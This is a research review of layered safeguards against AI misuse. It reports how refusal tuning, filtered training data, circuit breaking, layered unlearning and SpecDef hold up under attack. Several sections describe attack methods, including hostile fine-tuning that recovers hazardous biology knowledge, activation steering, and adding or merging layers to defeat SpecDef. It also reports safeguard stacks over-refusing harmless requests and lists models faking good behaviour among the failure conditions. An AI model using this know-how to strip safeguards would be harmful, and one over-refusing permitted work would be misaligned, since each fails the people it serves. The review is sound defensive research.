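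### Which techniques might fail together

Where measurements are missing, it may help to ask what would make each technique fail. Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that could defeat a technique. The techniques were training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, supervision of a strong model by a weaker one, debate between AI systems, representation engineering, a proposed "Scientist AI" that explains but does not act, and iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems. The table shows their verdicts on training on human feedback, which refusal tuning often uses, and on representation engineering, in which they include circuit breaking.

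| Condition | Human feedback | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs so much that developers skip it | Not at risk | Not at risk |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | At risk | Not at risk |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | At risk | At risk |
| AI systems collude with one another | Not at risk | Not at risk |
| Narrow fine-tuning causes broad misbehaviour | At risk | Not at risk |
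| Judging an output is nearly as hard as producing it | At risk | At risk only if feedback is also used |
| Safety training generalises dangerously | At risk | At risk |

Dung and Mai list representation engineering as not at risk under the condition in the sixth row, because it doesn't depend on anyone judging outputs. The qualification in that row is not theirs. By their account, adding representation engineering to human feedback therefore covers three of the five conditions that threaten feedback training. The other two, faked good behaviour and dangerous generalisation, threaten both techniques. Feedback from another AI has all five weaknesses and is also vulnerable to collusion. Dung and Mai conclude that the techniques in common use have mostly the same weaknesses, and that representation engineering is worth including in a stack because its weaknesses differ.

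Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory and uncertain. Its entries carry no probabilities, and two techniques at risk from the same condition may not fail on the same occasion. Some entries are open to dispute. Dung and Mai see no evidence that representation engineering significantly harms performance, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking made Mistral 7B refuse far more harmless requests. Most of the conditions concern a misaligned model, not a user who supplies the start of an answer or retrains the weights, and the seven techniques include neither data filtering nor unlearning. The analysis gives a reason to test feedback training together with representation engineering, but it does not estimate how often both would fail.

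### How the costs add up

A harmless request has to get past every layer. If three layers each block 2% of harmless requests independently, together they block 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. The total would be 2% if all three blocked the same requests and 6% if each blocked different ones. Layers that make independent mistakes therefore stop more attacks than layers that make the same mistakes, but they also block more harmless requests. Ideally, the layers would miss different harmful requests but wrongly block the same harmless ones.

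When harmful requests are rare, blocking even a small percentage of harmless ones can affect many people. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a stack that blocks 5.9% of the harmless ones turns away about 59,000 of them to stop at most 100 harmful requests.

A developer can block fewer harmless requests by requiring two layers to flag a request before blocking it. The figures below assume independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones.

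| Arrangement | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10% | 2% |
| Two layers, either can block | 1% | 4.0% |
| Two layers, both must flag | 19% | 0.04% |

The third arrangement has two components but protects less well than one, so counting components says little about a stack's strength.

Combined safeguards can refuse more harmless requests than expected. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their adjustable safeguards to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. From measurements of each safeguard alone, they estimated that the whole stack would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that hosted models from four large developers tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than test questions with a hidden biosecurity risk. However, SecureBio's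 *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless requests.

Layers also use computing power, some during training and others when the model is in use. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of their training computation for filtering and saw no loss of unrelated abilities. A monitor needs extra computation for every request. Probes that read activations need far less than separate language-model classifiers, by orders of magnitude according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026.

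### What a fair test requires

A stack should be compared with the best single method at the same loss of usefulness. Otherwise the stack may win only because it refuses more. Let ASR_*i*(*c*) be the attack success rate of method *i* when the developer tunes it to lose no more than *c* in usefulness. The gain from stacking is then

$$G(c) = \min_i \mathrm{ASR}_i(c) - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{stack}}(c)$$

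Suppose refusal tuning alone has an attack success rate of 8% and refuses 2% of harmless requests, while a stack has an attack success rate of 4% and refuses 6%. If stricter refusal tuning alone would reach 3% while also refusing 6%, then *G* is −1 percentage point, and the extra layers have made protection worse for the same rate of over-refusal. A tester has to hold general ability steady as well as over-refusal, because usefulness covers both. Leaving out one layer at a time would also show which layers contribute.

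Tests must use attacks adapted to the whole stack. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, found that attacks aimed at successive layers defeated pipelines that blocked ordinary attacks. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's results, how strong a safeguard appeared depended heavily on the attack. One of their filters blocked every prompt with an automatically generated suffix but none of the fluent prompts. Their guard model cut the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%, but let 19% through under another that used a thirtieth of the search effort. When methods are built into the weights, an attacker adapting to them may also fine-tune the model or change its activations, alone or in combination with prompts.

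Tests of layered safeguards can measure three different quantities, which can be confused. Attacking each safeguard separately shows which harmful requests are vulnerable under both. Giving two safeguards identical prompts shows how often they fail together, the quantity in the correlation formula. Attacking the assembled system shows what a developer would face after release. None of these tests can replace another, and a claim about the whole stack requires the third.

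The training has to be repeated because the same method can produce different models. The order of the examples varies, and methods such as RMU choose a random direction. If refusal tuning gives attack success rates of 6%, 9% and 12% in three runs and a stack gives 5%, 8% and 11%, the one-point difference between the averages is small compared with the variation between runs. Attack results and judgements also vary. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, no pair of safeguards exceeded the baseline correlation after two attack runs, but five pairs did after a third, by amounts too small to mean anything. Their automated judge also gave different verdicts on 4.7% of pairs of repeated judgements.

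Such a test takes a lot of compute. There are eight combinations of the three methods, including using none, so running each combination three times requires 24 finished models. Training data has to be filtered before pretraining, so even if the combinations share pretrained models, the tester needs six of them, three trained on filtered data and three on unfiltered data.

### What developers disclose

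Developers' system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, describe stacks but rarely allow this kind of comparison. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists refusal training and an input filter for restricted biology and chemistry. Grok gave almost no harmful answers to single requests, even with jailbreaks, but it complied with 30% of requests in a test of multi-step malicious tasks. Before safeguards, it scored 91% on WMDP's biology questions and 90% on chemistry, so the knowledge that WMDP measures is still in the model, and protection depends on the refusals and the filter. xAI says that the filter refuses almost all direct requests, but gives no error rates and no results with one layer removed.

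OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger stack:

- refusal training, with a stricter setting for accounts that seem risky
- classifiers that read activations and can pause an answer while another check runs
- a two-stage monitor, in which fast classifiers pick out sensitive topics and a slower reasoning model decides what to block
- restrictions or bans on accounts, and wider access for vetted users

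The monitor's reasoning model sees only what at least one fast classifier has flagged, so it can't catch a message that all of them miss. The biology refusals are a separate layer, which OpenAI trained apart from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training doesn't guarantee that the two layers fail on different requests. The card reports results for refusals and monitors separately, so readers can't work out how often both miss the same request.

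SecureBio made the one outside measurement of Astra's biology safeguards in combination. Astra's safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed fewer harmless requests (95.3%, compared with 99%). The result doesn't show which layer caused either change. OpenAI keeps its fuller safeguards report private because the details could help attackers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

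Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how much protection a developer can add without changing the weights. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, the two models share the same weights, but the public version, Fable 5, has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Where its classifiers trigger, its scores fall to about the level of an older model, Opus 4.8. The security company NeuralTrust says the later Opus 5 uses a probe to screen all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a language-model classifier. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that Google DeepMind also uses a probe followed by a language-model classifier.

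Capability removal is the hardest layer to find in these accounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that methods of limiting capabilities are common for language models, but it makes no claim about the best combination of safeguards. OpenAI's card says its data processing reduces personal information, among other purposes, but doesn't make clear whether it also removes hazardous science. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 5* attributes that model's weaker cyber and biology abilities partly to avoiding relevant training, which could mean filtering the data or just not giving the model specialised practice. Anthropic has tested classifiers for removing hazardous text from pretraining data, but that research did not describe a released model. Outsiders can't easily supply the missing information. LatchBio,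 for example, could not separate the effect of classifiers from that of other safeguards in closed systems.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so every protection layer the provider has installed applies to users. When a developer releases the weights, the release includes only the layers built into them.

| Layer | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
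|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Remains | Remains, but a user can teach the missing material |
| Unlearning | Remains | Remains at first, but further training often reverses it |
| Refusal tuning | Remains | Remains at first, but fine-tuning or removing directions can undo it |
| Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | Remain | Remain at first, but a user can attack the activations or retrain the weights |
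| Steering and probes | The provider runs them | A user can leave them out |
| Filters, monitors and account bans | The provider runs them | A user can leave them out |

The first four rows assume that a hosted model's users cannot fine-tune it. If the provider sells fine-tuning, users can make some of the same changes to those layers, but the provider can still screen the training data and monitor the result.

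A provider can also repair a hosted model's safeguards after release. SecureBio found that models' scores on its test changed from one day to the next, which suggests that providers were adjusting their safeguards. A single test of a hosted model is therefore a poor guide to its later behaviour. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but can't recall existing copies. The provider of a hosted model couldn't recall stolen weights either. Anyone who stole the weights behind Fable 5 would also have the weights of Mythos 5, without the classifiers.

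SecureBio found the strongest safeguards in a few capable closed models, but notes that these offer little practical security if equally capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. O'Brien and colleagues say that the field still lacks a robust science of managing the risks of open weights. Filtering the training data is the most promising layer for open-weight models because it leaves less hidden knowledge to recover. However, Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that in models trained on DNA and protein sequences, harmful knowledge may persist after filtering and be recoverable with common techniques. For open-weight language models, developers can combine filtering with a method that changes the weights, such as circuit breaking, although one combined attack has defeated filtering and circuit breaking together.

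## Filtered training data plus circuit breaking: a direct test

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model trained on filtered data would still lack the filtered-out knowledge once an attacker had its weights, and whether circuit breaking could protect it where filtering did not. They built small language models with each defense alone and with both together, then attacked them.

### The models and the filters

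Every model in the main experiments has 6.9 billion weights and the same architecture. O'Brien and colleagues trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on a 50-billion-token mixture, half of it web pages and the rest mainly academic papers, instruction-following examples and Wikipedia. They weighted the mixture towards science so that the unfiltered model would learn some hazardous knowledge. That model scored 52.8% on WMDP's full set of biology questions. One training run took about five days on 128 processors.

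The team built the keyword list by having Llama 3.3 70B pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazard-related biology. The list has 6,178 terms, and the filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. In a test on labelled documents, it flagged 98% of the hazard-related ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazard-related. More than a third of the test documents were hazard-related, a far higher share than on the open web, so most of what the keywords catch in real training data is probably harmless. A classifier can then clear some of the flagged documents, but it still errs towards deletion, rejecting any document with a passage it rates as more than about 1% likely to be hazardous.

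The strong filter deletes every document flagged by the keyword list, without using the classifier. This removes 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter does the same in the first phase but uses the classifier in the second, where it deletes 4.96%. It is weak only by comparison, because both filters use the keyword list alone on ten-elevenths of the training tokens. The filtered models repeated a little of their data so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

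The team then added circuit breaking to some of the models, with or without latent adversarial training. They chose it because it had resisted tampering better than the other post-training methods in an earlier comparison. It changes small add-on matrices at six of the model's 32 layers. Zou and colleagues originally trained circuit breakers on harmful answers, but here the method targets biology knowledge, which makes it a form of unlearning, much like RMU.

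### Scores before any attack

EleutherAI, the research organisation where three of the team work, published scores for several of the circuit-broken models. The table compares these with the paper's scores for filtering, all as percentages. "Multiple choice" refers to the 868 WMDP questions left after removing guessable ones, and "general ability" is the average score on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

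| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 27.4 | 24.4 | 56.4 |
| Strong filter and circuit breaking | 25.0 | 26.1 | 52.6 |
| Strong filter and circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 27.8 | 24.0 | 56.6 |

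On cloze questions, the strong filter reduced the model's accuracy to the 25% expected from guessing. On multiple-choice questions, it removed only about 42% of the unfiltered model's margin above guessing, while circuit breaking with latent adversarial training removed about 87%.

Some of the filtered models' remaining accuracy may come from skill at choosing between options. The strongly filtered model still scored 49.1% on the 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. The options in the cleaned set could contain milder clues of the same kind. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether filtering had lowered scores by making the model less familiar with multiple-choice tests. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, and both gained only about two points.

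The crude keyword deletion seems to have been unnecessary. A model trained on classifier-filtered data in both phases scored 35.3% on multiple choice and 25.7% on cloze questions, close to the strong filter's results, and 57.4% on general ability.

The bottom row shows no advantage from combining the two methods. Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training already scored close to random guessing, so filtering could lower the score very little further, and with 868 questions, chance alone can move a score by a point or two. Without latent adversarial training, the combination also lowered general ability by about 3.5 points. Most of that came from HellaSwag, which fell by 7.7 points, and MMLU, which fell by 5.5. The models would have to be attacked to find out whether the second layer was worth adding.

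### Each layer under attack

When the team put 16 worked examples in the prompt, the circuit-broken models were best at withholding correct answers, followed by the filtered models and then the unfiltered model. The ranking was the opposite, on average, when the team used an automated search to find a prompt prefix, tuned on 32 separate questions.

Altering the activations was surprisingly effective against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but not on cloze questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the alterations made the models better at exploiting the answer format. This is plausible because the team tuned the alterations on only 32 questions, which could hardly have taught the models the answers to hundreds of others. Filtering resisted the alterations better than circuit breaking with latent adversarial training did on cloze questions, but worse on multiple-choice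 questions.

Fine-tuning showed much clearer differences between the layers of defence. In the hostile version, the team trained each model for about 10,000 steps, or two passes through WMDP's collection of 24,453 hazard-related papers (305 million tokens in all). They did this four times per model, twice changing all the weights and twice changing only small add-on matrices. The collection includes papers used to write WMDP's questions, so the attack also prepares the models for the test.

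The filtered models were still the most resistant. The team reports that earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps at most, and that the longest attack in the earlier studies they list ran for 3,000 steps, by Łucki and colleagues. The papers used in the attack contain the knowledge that filtering removed, so resistance here means only that the models relearned it slowly.

The team also fine-tuned on the 80,000 filtered-out documents that the classifier scored as most hazardous. For the same number of tokens, the models learned less from these than from the papers, especially as measured by cloze questions. The team expects the gap to narrow for an attacker who has all the removed data, which it has not released.

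O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training. One hostile run took about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours, compared with roughly 15,600 to train a model from scratch. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more. The team expects the main obstacle to be obtaining suitable text. They note that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make, but that sum also covered the questions, and they estimate that high-quality fine-tuning data alone would cost tens of thousands of dollars. They add that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such data affects the result.

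Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training. Circuit breaking must therefore have suppressed the knowledge in these models without removing it from the weights. A company that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on its own documents could accidentally disable the safeguard.

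### When the prompt contains the answer

The team asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the 1,000 questions based on paper abstracts so that experts could answer them unaided, while other people would find them hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models and the unfiltered model did well with the abstract in the prompt, but filtered models with circuit breaking still mostly failed to give the right answer.

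Circuit breaking can help here because it also disturbs activations on hazardous text in the prompt. However, the chart of these results does not include circuit breaking on an unfiltered model. Filtering alone failed this test, so circuit breaking may account for all of the improvement.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that the gap is less serious when the information comes from a search tool, because people could use the same tool without the model. The gap could even be useful for a hosted model, because a provider could train it on filtered data and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for vetted users. Adding circuit breaking would probably stop the model from using the database properly, so a developer would have to choose between protecting against supplied information and serving legitimate researchers this way.

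No version of the model resisted fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. Fine-tuning probably undoes the circuit breaking, and the abstract then supplies the information that filtering removed. The two layers have different weaknesses, but someone with the weights can permanently disable one and then deal with the other, so they don't need a single input that defeats both. Because harmless fine-tuning also weakened circuit breaking, a model that a company had fine-tuned for a legitimate purpose might fail the same test.

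### Where the pair did better

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that combining filtered training data with circuit breaking resists attacks better than either does alone. They report gains against few-shot prompts (those with worked examples) and altered activations. Their charts compare the combined models only with filtered models, so comparing them with circuit breaking alone requires separate charts. The table combines the results.

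| Test | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Some protection | Better than filtering | Better than filtering |
| Searched-for prefix | Better on average | Worse on average | Similar to filtering |
| Altered activations | Better on cloze questions | Better on multiple choice, with latent adversarial training | Better than filtering |
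| Harmless fine-tuning | Scores unchanged | Soon fails | Not reported |
| Hostile fine-tuning | Resists longest | Fails much sooner | Similar to filtering, perhaps slightly better |
| Answer in the prompt | Fails | Not reported | Resists |
| Fine-tuning, then answer in the prompt | Fails | Not reported | Fails |

For few-shot prompts, there is little evidence that combining filtering and circuit breaking works better than either defense alone, because circuit breaking alone already outperformed filtering alone. The evidence is stronger for altered activations, where each defense was weaker in one question format. In the other rows, the combination seems to have roughly matched the better single defense.

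Combining the two layers has some value even though the pair only matches the better layer on each test. An attacker will use whichever attack works best, so a safeguard's worst result matters more than its average. Filtering alone fails when the prompt contains the answer, and circuit breaking alone fails after a little fine-tuning. The pair withstood hostile fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, and it also held up when the prompt contained the answer. An attacker therefore has to use two methods where one would have been enough. This helps most with a hosted model that users cannot fine-tune, and least with an open-weight model, where anyone able to fine-tune it could easily add text to the prompt.

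### Adding false documents

If a gap in a model's knowledge slows retraining, false knowledge might slow it further. Researchers at Anthropic had already reported some success in changing a model's beliefs by training it on synthetic documents. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazard-related papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other replaced the content with a jumble of school-level cell biology. The team mixed each version into the second phase of training for a strongly filtered model.

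Adding the false papers gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone. They seemed to slow relearning slightly on multiple-choice tests, but they also often raised the models' scores. False statements should not teach true answers, so the team suspects that text full of biological vocabulary made the models better at guessing. The team also thinks that rewriting each paper separately produced scattered errors instead of a consistent false belief. More carefully planned documents might work better, but multiple-choice questions would be a poor way to test them.

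### The same pair on chat models

The main models had no formal instruction tuning and no refusal tuning, so these results are weak evidence about willingness. O'Brien and colleagues tested willingness in a smaller experiment on two chat models released by another team, each with 1.7 billion weights. One was trained on ordinary data, and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. GPT-4o scored their replies to 250 harmful requests for compliance and usefulness. Higher scores in the table mean more help with harmful requests, and "fine-tuning" means hostile fine-tuning of all the weights.

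| Added safeguard | Few-shot, ordinary data | Few-shot, filtered data | Fine-tuning, ordinary data | Fine-tuning, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

This experiment is small, but it includes every combination of the two layers. With plain circuit breaking, the pair did better than either layer alone under both attacks. With latent adversarial training, the pair was again slightly better under fine-tuning, but adding filtered data raised the few-shot score from 0.09 to 0.70, so most of the protection that the best single layer had provided was lost. This reversal is hard to explain because the two versions of circuit breaking are so similar, and it may partly reflect variation between training runs. The team warns that results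 from such small models may not extend to large ones.

Without circuit breaking, the model trained on filtered data was more vulnerable to few-shot prompts than the ordinary one. Other researchers had seen similar effects and suggested that a model may need to have read harmful text to avoid producing it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply, which don't depend on exact facts. Specialist knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so deleting those documents can keep a model from learning it. This would explain why filtering did well in the biology experiments and badly here, though the experiments also differ in model size, type of training and attack.

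The team also trained the chat models to comply with harmful requests but give wrong instructions, a variant of the false-document method. On plain requests, this raised the filtered model's score from 0 to 0.27.

### How far the results extend

Even without filtering, the 6.9-billion-weight model answered only 43.2% of the cleaned multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size with far more training. Filtering could therefore lower the score by only about 18 points before it reached the level of guessing. A more capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in the training data, and these experiments can't show how often that would happen.

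The questions are also only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues describe their attacks as giving a lower bound on the worst case, since other tampering methods could well recover more. Deleting more than 8% of the documents may have effects that standard benchmarks miss. The team repeated each attack at least three times but lists only one trained model for each setting, so small differences between settings could come from chance in training.

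Lee and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for filtering. They reached a similar conclusion using models of up to 500 million weights and attacks of at most 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning, but they did not test filtering combined with circuit breaking. Several large developers have mentioned filtering their pretraining data for safety, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that explained in detail what it had removed or how it had measured the effect. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the page that accompanies the unfiltered model, encourages others to attack the released models because the field has no standard benchmark for tamper resistance.

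No published experiment seems to compare the combination of refusal tuning, capability removal and representation engineering with each method alone. The chat-model experiment comes closest. Its models refused most plain harmful requests before the team added circuit breaking, so their earlier training had probably taught them to refuse. But the experiment included no models without that training, and the filter removed toxic text rather than hazardous knowledge.

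The released models would make such a comparison cheaper because the suite already includes filtered and unfiltered models trained in the same way, and pretraining is the most expensive part. Researchers could give both the same instruction training, with and without refusals, and then apply circuit breaking to half of the resulting models. They would have to apply circuit breaking last, or test it again after any later training, because further training on harmless text was enough to undo it.

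## Combining methods within training to resist relearning

A developer with a finished model can't filter the data it was trained on, and ordinary fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking. Other combinations require only further training. Researchers have tried unlearning unwanted material in stages, making a model harder to retrain after unlearning, and training a model to forget harmful answers while it learns safe ones.

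### Unlearning in stages

Deeb and Roger found that retraining a model on some forgotten facts brings back others. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that this happens because ordinary unlearning creates one inhibitor for the whole forget set, so retraining on any part of the set disables it everywhere. Layered Unlearning tries to create several inhibitors that cover different parts of the set.

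The developer divides the forget set into *k* parts, *F*₁ to *F*ₖ, and applies an existing unlearning method *U* once per stage. With *R* as the ordinary retain set, stage *i* computes

$$\theta_i = U\big(\theta_{i-1},\; F_1\cup\dots\cup F_i,\; R\cup F_{i+1}\cup\dots\cup F_k\big)$$

The second argument is what the model must forget at that stage, and the third is what it must keep. With three parts, A, B and C, the stages are as follows.

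| Stage | Forget | Retain | Inhibitor the stage should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C and *R* | One covering A |
| 2 | A and B | C and *R* | One covering A and B |
| 3 | A, B and C | *R* | One covering all three |

In stage 1, the model can't forget A by suppressing the whole topic, because it would then lose B and C too. It has to use something that distinguishes A from the other two. If an attacker later retrains the finished model on B, this should disable the inhibitors from stages 2 and 3, which both cover B. C then returns, but the inhibitor from stage 1 still suppresses A. Retraining on C should disable only the inhibitor from stage 3, so neither A nor B returns. Retraining on A should disable all three inhibitors and bring everything back.

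The protection therefore goes only from later parts to earlier ones. It could go both ways if stage 2 produced an inhibitor for B alone, which Qian and colleagues say depends on the unlearning method.

Layered Unlearning was first tested on two small synthetic tasks. In one, a one-layer model learned to predict sequences built from three tokens. After ordinary unlearning, retraining on one part of the unlearned data raised accuracy on the other part from about 34% to 77%. After Layered Unlearning, it rose only to about 52%. The two models had scored almost the same before retraining, so ordinary tests could not have shown which was more resistant. Copying the attention weights from the layered model into the other model transferred nearly all of the resistance.

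### Retraining on questions and on text

In the main experiments, Qian and colleagues randomly split WMDP questions into three parts and applied Layered Unlearning to Zephyr 7B with RMU and with SimNPO, a variant of NPO. They then attacked each model by retraining it on some parts and recorded its best accuracy on the others. The retraining data was either multiple-choice questions or raw text on the same material.

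The table averages their results for retraining on a single part. Figures are percentages of questions answered correctly, so lower is better, and random guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Earlier parts, after questions on a later part | Earlier parts, after text on a later part | Later parts, after questions on an earlier part | Later parts, after text on an earlier part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
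| RMU | 41.0 | 47.3 | 44.0 | 47.3 |
| Layered RMU | 30.3 | 40.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| SimNPO | 51.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50.7 |
| Layered SimNPO | 43.0 | 44.7 | 40.7 | 38.7 |

Layered RMU protected the earlier parts, as predicted, but made the later parts slightly easier to recover. Raw text was a stronger attack than questions. Averaged over both directions, layering RMU reduced recovery by four percentage points when the attacker used questions, but by less than one point when it used text. Qian and colleagues suggest that text realigns the model's internal representations more directly, which would matter most for a method like RMU that works by disturbing them.

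SimNPO gained about nine points under both attacks and in both directions. Qian and colleagues describe its improvement as weaker than RMU's, but in these single-part tests SimNPO's gain was larger and held up better.

Layered Unlearning also trains for longer, which might explain its gains. This is unlikely for RMU, because extra training alone would not obviously protect A from retraining on C while leaving C exposed to retraining on A. SimNPO does not show this asymmetry, so its results are weaker evidence that the order of the stages matters.

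If the one-way barrier holds for other material, a developer should put the most dangerous knowledge in the first part. Someone who retrained the model on more widely available text would then be less likely to recover it. The experiments used random splits, so they did not test this arrangement. An attacker who already had some of the most dangerous material could still use it to recover the rest.

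Adding more parts quickly becomes difficult. The model must learn to tell every pair of parts apart, which means 3 pairs for three parts and 45 for ten. A full test would also require retraining on every possible selection of parts, or 6 for three parts and 1,022 for ten. Qian and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on unrelated text.

They also suggest using the same idea for alignment, though they did not try it. A developer could first make a model harmless but unhelpful, then train it to be helpful while keeping it harmless.

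### Making an unlearned model harder to retrain

Another option is to keep the unlearning method unchanged and interfere with any training that follows. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to increase the number of steps training takes to converge, which is the point where further steps barely reduce the loss.

The number depends on curvature, which is how sharply the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, a large step overshoots and can make the model worse. Let *L* be an upper limit on the curvature, *θ*₀ the starting weights and *θ*\* the weights with the lowest loss. Even under favourable conditions, the standard guarantee for the best method that uses only slopes requires

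$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}}-1$$

steps to bring the loss within *ε* of its minimum. Making *L* four times larger roughly doubles this number.

Rosati and colleagues prove that the curvature has a lower bound that grows with the singular values of the model's weight matrices. A singular value measures how much a matrix stretches its input in a particular direction. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a number *α*. It then inserts an extra layer beside each of these layers to cancel the change, so the model's output stays the same.

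Suppose a layer multiplies a single number by 3. With *α* = 10,000, SpecDef would replace it with one layer that multiplies by 30,000 and another that multiplies by 0.0001. Together they still multiply by 3, but adding just 0.0001 to the second layer's multiplier doubles the output. Someone who fine-tunes the model must therefore take extremely small steps, which may be too small to teach it anything, because larger steps can make the model collapse.

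SpecDef barely changed the model's general ability. With *α* between 1,000 and a billion, scores on MMLU and three other benchmarks moved by at most one point. This also means SpecDef removes no knowledge. The released model still needs unlearning or refusal tuning to make it safer, and SpecDef's role is to stop later training from undoing that work.

### Results from three starting models

Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a model with no unlearning, a model unlearned with gradient difference, and one unlearned with ELM, a method for erasing a concept. They retrained each on 1,020 of WMDP's biology questions and tested it on another 255. A run ended when accuracy passed 60%, when the model collapsed (defined as a doubling of perplexity on ordinary text), or after 510 steps.

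The table shows final accuracy in per cent and the number of steps, averaged over three runs at the lowest learning rate (the setting that controls step size).

| Starting model | No SpecDef | *α* = 1,000 | *α* = 2,500 | *α* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 60.7 after 93 steps | 45.2 after 43, some runs collapsed | 42.8 after 50, all collapsed | 24.4 after 16, all collapsed |
| ELM | 61.6 after 120 steps | 42.4 after 176, some runs collapsed | 30.5 after 46, all collapsed | 20.4 after 13, all collapsed |
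| Gradient difference | 46.7 after 510 steps | 18.0 after 20, all collapsed | 15.8 after 13, all collapsed | 17.5 after 10, all collapsed |

The low step counts on the right reflect models that collapsed quickly rather than learned quickly. Rosati and colleagues count a collapse as a successful defence because an attacker wants a working model.

The paper concludes that combining defences helps because SpecDef needed a smaller *α* after gradient difference, but the evidence is thin. At the four higher learning rates, every run with *α* = 1,000 collapsed, whichever of the three starting models it used. The advantage appears only at the lowest rate, and ELM did not provide it. Other teams trained the unlearned models, so the difference may also reflect their training methods.

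The stronger reason to combine ELM and SpecDef is that they have separate roles. The ELM model without SpecDef regained over 60% accuracy within 33 steps, on average, at every learning rate except the lowest. If a model had SpecDef but no unlearning, a user could just ask it for the information.

SpecDef protected refusals less reliably. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmful questions and answers, again at the lowest learning rate. The ordinary model took 293 steps to pass a harmfulness score of 60%. With *α* = 1,000, the runs stopped after an average of 33 steps with an average score of 67.4%, even though at least one collapsed. High curvature produces larger updates, so an *α* too small to break the model can speed up the attack. Only *α* = 1,000,000 made every run collapse at every learning rate.

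### What an attacker can undo

Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on their own method. If the largest singular value in a model is *M*, an attacker who understands the defence can reduce it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

by making the model about *k* times larger. With *k* = 3, a singular value of a million falls to 100. The defender can raise *α* a thousandfold at almost no cost, but the attacker needs only a modest increase in computing power to compensate.

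Experiments confirmed that an attacker can get around SpecDef by adding layers to the model. On a Llama model with one protected layer and *α* set to a million, the retrained model passed 60% accuracy after 100 steps with two added layers. With *α* set to a billion, three added layers were enough. The attack took more compute on a small chat model in which SpecDef protected every layer. The attacker needed about four times as many parameters for *α* = 100,000 and ten times as many for *α* = 10 million. At the stronger setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

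The team proves that, under standard assumptions about inputs and activation functions, a method can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. Any method that does this is open to the same attack as SpecDef. The team also acknowledges a simpler attack on SpecDef, in which an attacker who recognises the compensating layers merges them back into their neighbours.

Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of defence for preventing accidents, such as a company's fine-tuning unintentionally removing a safeguard, not for stopping determined attackers. But SpecDef prevents training on any data, including the company's own. People often choose open-weight models because they can adapt them, so a developer who used SpecDef would lose much of the benefit of releasing one. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions will block only harmful training.

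### Training for unlearning and safe replies together

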